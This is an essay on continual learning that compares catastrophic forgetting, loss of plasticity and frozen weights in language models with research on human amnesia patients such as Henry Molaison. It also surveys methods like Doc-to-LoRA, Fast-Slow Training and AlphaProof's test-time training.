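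The effect in people was in the same direction but much weaker. Among people who learned the second task, those in the 30-degree group were more likely than those in the 180-degree group to use the second rule on the old plants, by somewhere between 8 and 31 percentage points. The average combines two kinds of learner. "Lumpers" applied one rule to every plant. They learned the second task faster and could place a plant whose winter location they had never seen, but they suffered more interference. "Splitters" kept the first task intact and remembered more about individual plants, but they generalized poorly. Holton and colleagues reproduced both types in networks by changing the size of the networks' initial weights.

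Another comparison of brains and networks, *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, also found that tasks interfered when they were similar but not identical. These experiments undermine the common claim that people have simply solved forgetting. But we can't infer much from two tasks of 120 trials each about knowledge that people have used for years, and the networks were far simpler than a language model.

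A lumper who meets a new plant applies a general rule, which takes only a small inference. A splitter has more stored answers but nothing to apply to a plant she hasn't seen. Protecting individual memories from each other can therefore leave a learner with fewer general rules and more to work out in new cases.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough may have trouble learning new material, even if it doesn't need to retain the old. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, one pair after another. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling scores on new pairs meant the networks were getting worse at learning. Early on, the best networks classified up to 88%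 of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and some did worse.

The performance of a simulated ant-shaped robot trained by reward improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot failed every time, even though neither its body nor the floor had changed. Most units in its network had stopped responding to any input.

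Keeping the weights small prevented much of the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues got their best results by resetting a tiny proportion of little-used units at random during training, so networks don't inevitably lose plasticity. It's unclear how much the problem affects language models, which were too expensive to include in such a study. The essay on continual learning argues that large models already use some of the remedies, including normalization, which keeps activations within a moderate range. But Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made their networks worse.

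### How much language models forget

Developers train a language model in several stages, and each stage could damage what the model learned earlier. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this for almost 30 combinations of model and further training in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions before and after the further training, counted those it got right the first time but wrong the second, and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. An average score would miss much of this forgetting, because a model can forget one fact while learning another.

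| Model | Further training | Knew before | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32 billion weights) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 79.0% | 1.3% |
| LIMO (32 billion) | A small set of worked solutions | 74.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | A large amount of programming text | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) | Following instructions | 54.5% | 10.8% |
| OpenMath2 (8 billion) | A large amount of mathematics | 54.5% | 28.8% |

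Both columns give percentages of all the questions. Most of the losses are much smaller than Harmon and colleagues had expected from earlier research on continual learning. They suspect that INTELLECT-2 forgot so little because its training had hardly changed it. OpenMath2 forgot the most, getting wrong more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

Some of this loss reflects the format of the answers rather than missing knowledge. Models trained on narrow material sometimes wrapped their answers in computer code, or gave a number where the test required a letter. OpenMath2 even lost 17.1 of its 30.5 percentage points in mathematics, the subject it had just trained on, so much of its drop probably came from answering in the wrong format. This is still a serious problem for users, but it should be much easier to fix than missing facts.

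Larger models tended to forget a little less. After learning to follow instructions, Qwen2.5 models forgot the answers to 8.5% of the questions at 3 billion weights and 6.7% at 32 billion. Transformer had reported some evidence that larger language models forget more, and earlier studies disagree. But these measurements cover the training that developers actually use.

A language model has a set of weights for each token, which it uses to score that token as the possible next one. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that when a model trains on new text, much of the forgetting occurs in the weights of tokens that rarely appear in that text. A likely reason is that training lowers the score of every token that doesn't come next. Long training on Korean, for example, would repeatedly lower the scores of many English tokens and rarely raise them. A small change to the training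 procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings without harming the new learning. (Training was unstable in the eighth.) Repairing those weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be in place while the model learns.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, asked when a model can learn without forgetting anything. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to do another kind of addition. With ordinary training, the model lost the ability to do the earlier tasks as it learned each new one. When it instead wrote its own examples of the old tasks before each new one and trained on those as well, it forgot nothing. A language model can produce these replay examples because it has learned to generate text like its training data, so developers don't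 need to keep the original data. The method also removed nearly all the forgetting when a model with a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

Replay could not overcome a lack of storage capacity. Other research suggests that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with six million weights holds only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of that size mostly on English, using 17,000 tokens per weight. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without this loss. Most of their models were tiny, but the finding may also apply to deployed models. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight because small models are cheap to run, and those models should have the least capacity left for anything new.

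### Whether context protects the weights

A model that learns from its context doesn't change its weights, so it can't damage them. *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, 2025) proposes teaching a model a series of tasks this way and reports that doing so reduces forgetting.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) examines how tasks can also interfere inside a prompt. Suppose a prompt lists flats in one town that cost 3 per unit of size, then an equal number of similar flats in another town that cost 5. A simple attention layer that fits one line to all of them will estimate a price of 4 per unit. For a flat of size 4 in the first town, it will predict 16 instead of 12. The old examples are still in the prompt, so a better model can use the town's name to pick out the right ones, whereas forgetting in weights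 left the two-weight network with no record of its first lesson.

Context might also reduce forgetting when the weights do change. Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind presented results on this at a machine learning conference in 2026. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* proposes that this happens because a model that has inferred its task from context can make more targeted changes to its weights.

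The two-weight network shows how this could work. We can add a third input, with a starting weight of zero, that is 1 during the new task and 0 otherwise. The new example is then (1, 0, 1). Training splits the correction between the first and third weights, and the weights become (0.25, 0.5, −0.25). The new answer is now correct at 0, and the old answer falls to 0.75 instead of 0.5, so a signal that only identifies the task halves the forgetting. The gate in the garden model reduces forgetting in a similar way, but more thoroughly.

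This protection may also limit new learning, since fewer weight changes add less new knowledge as well as doing less damage to old knowledge. Russin and colleagues' network retained little of what it could already solve from context, because its weights hardly changed. It is still unknown how this trade-off works out in a large language model that keeps training, but Chan's idea of better-aimed changes is more promising than just making fewer changes.

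### The price of a stored answer

Forgetting adds to the burden of storing anything in weights, because someone has to prevent or repair the damage. In the earlier example with invented figures, learning an answer took 2,000 units of computation, and storing it saved computation overall from the 21st case on. Marek and colleagues normally used one replayed example for every four new ones. If replay adds a quarter to the 2,000 units, the saving starts at the 26th case, which is a fairly small difference. The burden grows much more when a model has no room left, because every new answer then pushes out part of an old one.

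Learning in weights has other problems that replay doesn't solve. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) points out that most methods against forgetting still rely on gradient descent, which is slow and needs many examples. Even a network that forgot nothing would therefore be poorly suited to storing a fact it had seen only once.

When storage takes more resources, that favours using context first, and search only after that. The system can read an answer back from a note without working anything out, and it needs to search only when no note covers the case or when notes have to be combined. Ku, Griffiths and Chan compare this choice with evolution in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*. Genes adapt to conditions that stay the same for generations, while unpredictable conditions favour animals that can adjust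 during their lives. This fits Shah's expectation that weights would hold general abilities and memory would hold most facts.

Forgetting can also damage the ability to search. A planner inside a network and the rules of thumb that guide it consist of weights, like everything else the network has learned. OpenMath2's score on logic questions fell by 24.2 percentage points from 42.5%, although some of that drop must again come from how it answered. A network that kept training on one office's paperwork might get quicker at the paperwork but worse at planning anything else. Freezing the weights preserves whatever ability to search the network had at release.

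People can store a single experience without much harm to their other memories, so they should rely on stored answers more than a network that needs replay to store each one. They still search, which strengthens the earlier argument that a frozen network has at least as much use for search as people do.

### Why developers freeze the weights

Forgetting is one reason developers stop training a model before they release it. Dohare and colleagues write that continuing to train on new data usually doesn't work well, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. The usual solution is a full retraining, which they say can cost millions of dollars for a language model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly says that updating a model during use usually either causes catastrophic forgetting or provides so little useful data that only very small changes are possible.

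Developers keep changing a model's weights after it has learned a great deal. They train it on general text, then more selected text, then instructions, and then by reinforcement learning. The essay on continual learning argues that this sequence couldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned before, and Harmon and colleagues' figures support that. Forgetting explains why developers are careful about what they train on and in what order, but not why they stop training at release.

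Safety better explains why companies freeze the weights of deployed models. Transformer notes that if every piece of user feedback changed a model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. A company would also have trouble knowing what it was selling. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Chan makes the same point about evaluation and alignment methods, many of which assume a single, unchanging model. With frozen weights, a company can test one version and know that every customer gets it.

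Learning after deployment is also difficult when a model serves many users. If they all share the same weights, what one person teaches the model affects everyone else, and a correction that is right for one office may be wrong for the next. Separate weights for each user would avoid this but take up a lot of space. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 200 million gigabytes. Giving each user a small set of extra weights on top of a shared model is far more practical. Transformer compares the size of such a set to a short phone video. At 100 megabytes each, a million sets would need 100,000 gigabytes, which a large company can easily store. The company would still have to train each user's weights and check the results. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, a model trained with extra weights of this kind also learned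 less and forgot more than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

These reasons don't come from companies' own accounts of their decisions, so their relative importance is uncertain. Researchers seem to have made the most progress on forgetting, at least in small models. Better methods would make it cheaper to update a model every month or every week, with tests before each release. Developers would still have to decide whose conversations should be allowed to change a model that millions of people use, so more frequent releases are likely to come before public models that learn from every user.

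## People who can no longer form lasting memories

Brain damage can cause anterograde amnesia, in which people keep most of what they knew but can't form lasting memories of anything new. Their state is similar to that of a deployed network whose weights a company has frozen. Byrnes writes that a person without continual learning would have complete anterograde amnesia. Transformer compares deployed models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself because he can't form new memories. If the comparison is sound, these patients should show how well people can plan after they stop learning.

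### Henry Molaison

Researchers knew Henry Molaison as H.M. until his death in 2008. He had severe epilepsy, and in 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the front part of both his hippocampi, along with both amygdalae and some of the nearby cortex. His seizures became much rarer, but he could no longer remember what had just happened. Nearly 100 researchers worked with him over the next five decades. They tested his memory with words, faces, tunes and mazes, and found it severely impaired for almost every kind of material.

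*The Nature of Amnesia* reports that he had an above-average IQ, normal language and perception, and a short-term memory that held information for about 30 seconds. He understood complicated sentences and got jokes that depended on double meanings. Intelligence tests include problems that people have to work out on the spot, so some short reasoning apparently doesn't require new lasting memories. His scores stayed steady on the four subtests that researchers followed for 48 years, but those subtests, which include vocabulary and general information, depend heavily on what he had learned before the operation. The steady scores are therefore better evidence of preserved knowledge than of search.

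### What he went on learning

Molaison could still learn some skills, so his synapses were not frozen. In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that he had learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He became faster and made fewer errors over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. He retained the skill for nearly a year. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) added that he showed some perceptual learning and some memory of very simple mazes. *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, by Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, reported that all 28 of the amnesic patients studied learned normally to keep a pointer on a moving target.

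*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that researchers explained the mirror task to Molaison every time and that he used the explanation. The situation is similar for a language model that gets the same rule sheet in every prompt, except that Molaison's drawing also improved from one session to the next.

He even learned some facts, very slowly. In 1958 he moved to a house he had never seen. Eight years later, after walking through its rooms thousands of times, he could draw an accurate floor plan of it, and he could still do so in 1977, three years after he had moved out. A deployed network could answer questions about the same house every day for eight years without storing any of the layout in its weights.

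Another experiment with Molaison bears on Byrnes's claim that context can't supply concepts missing from training. People who have just read the word "episode" are more likely to complete "epi-" as "episode" than as "epic", even if they don't remember reading it. Molaison showed this effect with words he had known before his operation, but not with words that entered the dictionary after 1965. In this task, recent experience could activate a word he already knew but couldn't substitute for knowing it. However, when researchers flashed words on a screen, having read them earlier helped him identify new words as much as old ones, so recent experience could help even with unfamiliar words. Both effects are much simpler than learning a concept from a textbook.

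### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move five discs, she has to move the top four out of the way, move the largest, and then move the four back on top of it. Moving four discs is the same problem with one disc fewer, so the smallest number of moves for n discs is

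M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

That is 7 moves for three discs and 31 for five. Wentworth gave this sort of recursion as a reason to expect general-purpose search.

In 1981 Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that Molaison had learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without remembering doing it before. This suggested that people could turn a solution they had worked out into a habit, much as Molaison had learned mirror drawing. But in 2001 Xu and Corkin found that neither he nor another severely amnesic patient could learn the puzzle.

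The same year, Winter, Broman and colleagues (2001), in *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia*, described a patient, M.S., who learned normally within each day's session but poorly from one day to the next. M.S. later solved the puzzle by spontaneously using a rule about odd and even numbers. (In one common version, the player first moves the smallest disc to the target peg if the number of discs is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even.) Winter and colleagues concluded that M.S. had been consciously looking for solutions and then forgetting what worked. We would expect much the same from a frozen network that can search, which improves while its earlier attempts are in context and starts afresh in the next conversation.

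Results from other patients depend on how hard the puzzle is. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an experiment with six amnesic patients, five of whom had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows long-term heavy drinking. They practised with five discs on two consecutive days and improved less than healthy people. Another patient with the syndrome learned the three-disc version as quickly as healthy people.

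Amnesia needn't prevent someone from solving even the longer version, because the best next move depends only on where the discs are now. A player who has forgotten her plan can look at the pegs and make a new one. She has more trouble learning shortcuts over several days. These experiments mostly measured that kind of learning, so they are weak evidence about how well amnesic patients plan a single attempt.

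### Planning after surgery on one side

The two-step task, which Wang and colleagues used on their small network, measures planning more directly. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (2019), Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues gave a version of it to 19 healthy people and 19 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe from each patient, including on average 54% of the left hippocampus or 63% of the right. In each of 200 trials, the player chose between two spaceships. One flew to a red planet 70% of the time and to a purple planet otherwise, and the other did the reverse. The player then chose between two aliens on the planet where the ship landed, whose chances of giving a reward changed slowly.

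After a reward on an unusual flight, habit favours the same ship and planning favours the other. In simplified form, the researchers separated the two with

log odds of choosing the same ship again = β₀ + β₁R + β₂RT

where R is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and T is 1 after a usual flight and −1 after an unusual one. The number β₁ measures habit and β₂ measures planning. With the other two numbers at zero, a player with β₁ = 0.5 would choose the same ship again 62% of the time after a reward on an unusual flight. With β₂ = 0.5 instead, she would do so only 38% of the time.

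Healthy people mixed habit and planning fairly evenly, while the patients relied relatively more on habit. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), but a fuller model of the choices gave a similar result. The two groups earned about the same number of rewards, because rewards in this task depend mostly on chance.

Vikbladh and colleagues also asked people to remember where objects belonged in a virtual arena. The patients did worse than healthy people when they had to use the arena's boundary as a guide, but about as well when they could use a landmark inside it. Healthy people who were better at using the boundary also planned more in the spaceship task, but this relationship was much weaker in the patients. The researchers think planning and using the boundary rely on the same mechanism in the hippocampus, and *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal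 learning and decision making* turns this idea into a computational model.

Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, but the surgery had also removed other tissue, and years of epilepsy may have affected the rest of the brain. Still, damage to one side usually has subtle effects on cognition, nothing like Molaison's amnesia, so an inability to form new memories can't easily explain the patients' shift towards habit. More likely, the hippocampus does some of the planning. If so, Molaison's operation was more like freezing most of a network's weights and deleting part of the planner than like freezing all the weights.

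Some goal-directed behaviour doesn't seem to need the hippocampus. Vikbladh and colleagues note that damaging it hardly affects rats' behaviour in devaluation experiments, though these require much less planning than the spaceship task.

### Imagining a beach

Planning a trip requires imagining situations that haven't happened yet. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, Molaison answered, "whatever is beneficial". According to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, nobody published a formal study of his imagination.

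*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five patients with damage to both hippocampi with ten healthy people. The participants described ten new scenes, such as lying on a beach, visiting a museum or meeting a friend in the future. The patients' scenes averaged 27.5 for richness on a scale from 0 to 60, and the healthy people's averaged 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects, feelings and actions, and less than half as many spatial details. They often described scenes as separate images instead of one connected place.

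Hassabis and colleagues considered whether the patients had simply forgotten what they were describing. But each patient had a reminder of the scene in view, and none repeated details as if they had lost track. Giving one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells didn't improve his descriptions. The researchers concluded that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds an imagined scene together.

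Other researchers have disputed this. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported that their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events normally. But *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites two further studies in which such patients gave poor descriptions. The damage varies from patient to patient, and with groups as small as five, one or two unusual cases can change the result.

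One of the patients in the 2007 experiment, known as P01, imagined scenes as well as healthy people did despite severe amnesia. So a person can lose the ability to form lasting memories of events and still be able to imagine new events. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, noted that P01 still had about half the normal volume of hippocampal tissue, and that some of it was active in brain scans. That tissue may be enough for imagination but not for normal memory.

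Planning also involves asking what would happen if some step went differently. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that patients with damage to both hippocampi did this about as well as healthy people. The patients could break down a complicated event, reorder it and work out plausible alternatives, although the way they did it differed subtly from that of healthy people. Reordering events is probably closer to Benito's search for housing than describing a beach is, so these patients seem to have kept much of what planning requires.

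### Growing up with amnesia

Adults with amnesia had years to learn before their injury, so they are a fair match for Byrnes's comparison of a trained network to an adult brain. Their cases can show that a planner keeps working after most of its fast learning stops, but not that it could have developed without that learning.

Children who lose hippocampal tissue early are better evidence on this point. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with what researchers now call developmental amnesia. One had suffered hippocampal damage around birth, one at age four and one at age nine. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened during the day, yet they attended ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write. Their general knowledge was in the low average to average range.

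One of them, known as Jon, took part in Maguire and colleagues' study of imagination. Like P01, he could imagine new scenes normally despite losing about half of his hippocampal volume. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports a similar result for another patient. A person can therefore learn about the world, and imagine what might happen in it, without a good memory for individual events.

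But these young people are a poor match for a network with frozen weights, because they learned language and facts over many years, which must have required lasting changes somewhere in their brains. They are more like a network that learns slowly from everything it encounters but keeps almost no record of individual conversations. Their case fits the view that slow learning can supply the knowledge a planner uses, without storing each experience immediately.

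### A name after a minute

The way the brain remembers things for a minute or so partly determines how closely ordinary human thought resembles a network's use of context. Byrnes thinks that remembering a new acquaintance's name for that long already depends on synapses. One of his readers disagreed, citing the example of a sedative.

The sedative was Rohypnol. If it works by blocking synaptic changes, as Byrnes guessed, a name that people can still recall after taking it must be stored in some other way. The reader cited no experiment, only a belief that Claude had confirmed. Byrnes replied that a synapse must pass through temporary states as it changes, and that the drug might let these form but stop them from becoming permanent. He added that recently active neurons stay easier to activate for seconds or minutes, perhaps hours.

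Molaison's memory fits part of Byrnes's view. He could hold information for about 30 seconds without the tissue Scoville had removed, but usually lost it after that. The hippocampus therefore seems to matter well before a memory is a day old. His case doesn't show whether the hippocampus changes synapses permanently or only temporarily within the first minute. M.S., who improved normally within a session but not between sessions, may have had some intermediate form of memory that lasted for minutes or longer.

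When comparing people with networks, how long a change lasts matters more than whether it occurs in a synapse. A synaptic change that disappears after an hour is like the temporary weights in Dyna-2, which the Go program discarded after each game. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can produce the same predictions as a weight update without changing any weights, so even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a network doesn't need to change its weights to remember a name.

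How long people can think without lasting synaptic change affects how much human planning counts as evidence about frozen networks. If they can do so for only a few seconds, almost all of Benito's two-day search depended on such change. If temporary changes can last for hours, he could have spent an afternoon phoning landlords much as a network works within its context.

A frozen network can also keep far more information available than Molaison could. A million-token context holds about 6,000 times as many words as a person reads in 30 seconds. If Molaison had tried to find housing for 13 guests, he would probably have forgotten the first landlord's offer before he finished talking to the second. A network would still have both offers and the guest list in its context.

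## Networks whose weights keep changing in use

Developers can let a network's weights change after release, whereas surgeons could not restore the brain tissue Molaison had lost. Developers mostly avoid this in products because they worry about safety and about the network forgetting what it has already learned. In research, some language models now store documents in their weights, and others adjust some of their layers as they read. One mathematical system trains on a single problem before answering it.

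*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of such methods, sorts them by when the learning happens, where the system keeps the new ability and what drives the update. The last of these matters most for the balance between stored responses and search. Some methods copy available information into the weights so that the system doesn't have to read it again. Others adjust the weights until the system solves a problem it couldn't solve before, so the learning itself serves as a search.

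### Writing a document into weights

The Sakana AI method that one of Byrnes's commenters mentioned belongs to the first kind. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a slower technique called context distillation. A language model answers questions about a document with the document in its prompt, and a copy then learns to give the same answers without the document. This puts the document's contents into the copy's weights but can take several minutes per document.

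Doc-to-LoRA replaces this training with a second network, which reads the document once and directly produces the changes to the weights. Each change has the form

W′ = W + αBA

W is a table of the language model's existing weights, which stay fixed. B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W, and α sets the size of the change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 together hold 16,000. Researchers call such a set of additions a LoRA adapter.

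To train the second network, H, the researchers minimized

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

averaged over many documents c, questions x and answers y. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first set comes from the model with the document in its prompt, and the second from the model with only the adapter.

In one test, the model had to report a four-digit number hidden in a long, distracting text. With the text in its prompt, the small Gemma model could do this for up to 8,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. With an adapter, it almost always answered correctly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

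The main advantage is speed. For questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, Doc-to-LoRA wrote the material into weights in 0.2 seconds and kept 86% of the score. Ordinary distillation with 25 practice questions took 465 seconds and kept 75%. If leaving a document out of the prompt saves 0.1 seconds per question, Doc-to-LoRA saves time overall from the third question, and distillation only after about 4,650. This excludes the time spent training the second network, which is shared across all later documents. At this speed, it can be worth storing a document that a user will need only for an afternoon.

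The model still has to work out anything the document doesn't state. It kept only 66% of its score on DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic, but 91% on ROPES, whose questions require applying a general fact to a new situation.

The second network processes a long document in separate pieces and joins the resulting adapters, which is another reason to doubt, as Byrnes does, that this method could build up new understanding. Given a linear algebra textbook, it would process the chapter on eigenvectors without having learned anything from the chapter on matrices.

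*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter for a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The result shows that a large model's weights can hold a document well enough to recite much of it. The researchers have not yet measured how much such adapters help with real tasks.

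### Changing prompts and weights together

Some information may be better left out of the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model's weights and its prompts together, so that the prompts could hold details of the task. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between updating the prompts and updating the weights. First, another language model reads the model's attempts, including any errors, and suggests changes to the prompts. The method keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times while the prompts stay fixed.

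The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning that changed only the weights. They used models with 8 billion weights and estimated each method's eventual score by fitting curves to its progress.

| Task | Estimated ceiling, weights only | Estimated ceiling, both | Reduction in steps to match weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times |
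| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times |

Rewriting the prompts takes extra computation, so the saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in steps. The two methods did about equally well on tasks outside the training.

How much the prompts contributed depended on the task. When checking claims, the model scored 21.2% with both new weights and a new prompt, 11.6% with only the new weights, and 10.6% with only the new prompt. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. This partly supports the division between weights and memory that Shah expected.

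Fast-Slow Training also changed the model less than reinforcement learning alone did. At equal performance, the trained model's KL divergence from the original was up to 70% smaller. This seems to have preserved the model's ability to learn. After reinforcement learning alone on mathematics, the model was trained further on checking claims, and its score dropped to about 0% within 40 steps. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, the model learned to check claims almost as well as the original model did.

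In another experiment, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting program output and then to physics. On the second task, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%.

The most relevant test for search was a puzzle that required the model to find a path between two labelled points in a graph. At first the model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no rewards to learn from, and the score stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, the score began to rise around step 50. Feedback on the model's attempts showed where a path had gone wrong, so the prompts could improve before any reward arrived. With the improved prompts, the model solved a few puzzles, and training could then use those rewards to update the weights.

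This suggests that a problem-solving method can start out as written advice and later become part of the weights, much as the office worker stops consulting her rule sheet. But the experiment measured only whether the paths were correct, so it doesn't show whether the trained model compares paths or has learned a simpler trick for this kind of graph.

### Learning as a way of searching

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), reports that AlphaProof first trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. To solve the hardest problems, it keeps training after receiving them. It generates millions of variants of the problem and learns from trying to prove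 them.

Some variants restrict a statement to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit, according to Rute (2024), who passed on examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. For a much easier example than AlphaProof's problems, suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, both terms are even, so their sum is even. If n is odd, both terms are odd, so their sum is again even. These two variants together prove the whole statement. Variants usually won't do that, but the network can still learn from them which steps are useful in similar problems.

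Suppose a proof needs five steps and the network gives each correct step a probability of 1%. It then finds the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training on variants raises each probability to 20%, it succeeds about once in 3,125 attempts.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. AI systems reached gold-medal level a year later.

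AlphaProof's method is close to the full re-optimization that Wentworth imagined in 2020. AlphaProof still searches, but part of the search now happens during training, when it tries many proofs of many variants of the problem.

Similarly, a mathematician who is stuck on a hard problem tries special cases, and what she learns from them changes how she sees the original. AlphaProof therefore gives some support to the idea that planning and learning work best together on very hard problems. It doesn't show that the weights have to change, since a language model can also work through special cases in its context and refer back to the results.

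### Layers that learn as they read

AlphaProof's extra training is an example of test-time training, which means changing some of a network's weights while it is in use. Other designs do this on a much smaller scale, updating weights at every token or every few thousand tokens.

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *MesaNet*, built language models whose layers fit a simple rule to the text so far and refit it at each new token. Earlier designs approximate the best fit, but a MesaNet layer solves for it. For the two flats in the earlier example, of sizes 1 and 2 and prices 3 and 6, the best fit is

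w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ² = (3 + 12) / (1 + 4) = 3

If a third flat of size 1 sells for 4, the best fit becomes 19/6, or about 3.17.

Models whose layers fit themselves to the text so far as the model runs predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks, at sizes of up to about a billion weights, but they took more computation during use. The researchers relate this to the recent trend of spending more computation at run time. Each layer's optimization always has the same goal of fitting the text so far, so it is a poor example of general-purpose search, which has to accept new goals. The fitted numbers also last no longer than the input, so whether to call them weights or activations is largely a matter of taste.

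Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, in *Nested Learning* (2025), aim for changes that last longer. Like Byrnes, they compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia. Their design, Hope, has blocks of weights that update at different speeds, some after short stretches of text and others after long ones. Part of it also learns its own update rule. In one test, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. It did nearly as well as when it learned only one language if its memory updated at three different speeds.

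None of this seems to have reached the products that most people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) noted that continual learning at scale had not arrived in frontier models. Since then, no major developer appears to have announced a public model whose weights change as customers use it.

### When constant adjustment beats the best fixed weights

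A network can benefit from continuing to learn even when the world doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) compared learners that converge, whose weights settle on fixed values, with learners that track, whose weights keep following recent experience. Tracking did better than any converging method on the Black and White problem, a small prediction task in which the world never changed.

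A similar task with invented details shows how this can happen. Imagine a ring of 20 squares, ten white ones in a row and then ten black ones. At each step a learner moves one square left or right at random, after predicting the colour of the next square. It doesn't know where it is, and its only weight, w, is its estimate of the probability of white. After each step it updates

w ← w + α(c − w)

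where c is 1 for white and 0 for black. If α shrinks towards zero over time, w settles at 0.5, because half the squares are white. That is the best fixed value, but the learner's guesses are right only half the time.

If α stays at 1, w always equals the last colour seen, so the learner predicts that the next square will be the same colour. It is wrong only when it crosses a border between the colours. Four of the 20 squares are next to a border, and half of the moves from those squares cross it, so the learner is wrong 10% of the time. Even a learner that had a map and knew its position could not do better, because from a square next to a border, the next square is equally likely to be either colour.

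This is possible because experience tends to stay similar over short periods, a property Koop (2008) calls temporal coherence in *Investigating Experience*. A chess player's estimate of her chances, for example, usually changes little from one moment to the next. Koop concluded that forgetting can be useful because it frees a small memory for what matters now. Sutton and his colleagues also found that tracking helped in computer Go, where a program can adapt its judgement to the current position. Dyna-2's temporary weights rely on the same idea.

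Learners were also allowed to tune α from experience. This greatly improved long-term performance on the Black and White problem but had only a small effect on a comparable task where the weights could converge. A good learning rule therefore helps a system that keeps learning much more than one that soon stops.

For a similar reason, tracking reduces the need for search. A tracker's weights only have to suit the current stretch of experience, so N, the number of situations in Hubinger and colleagues' model, is small.

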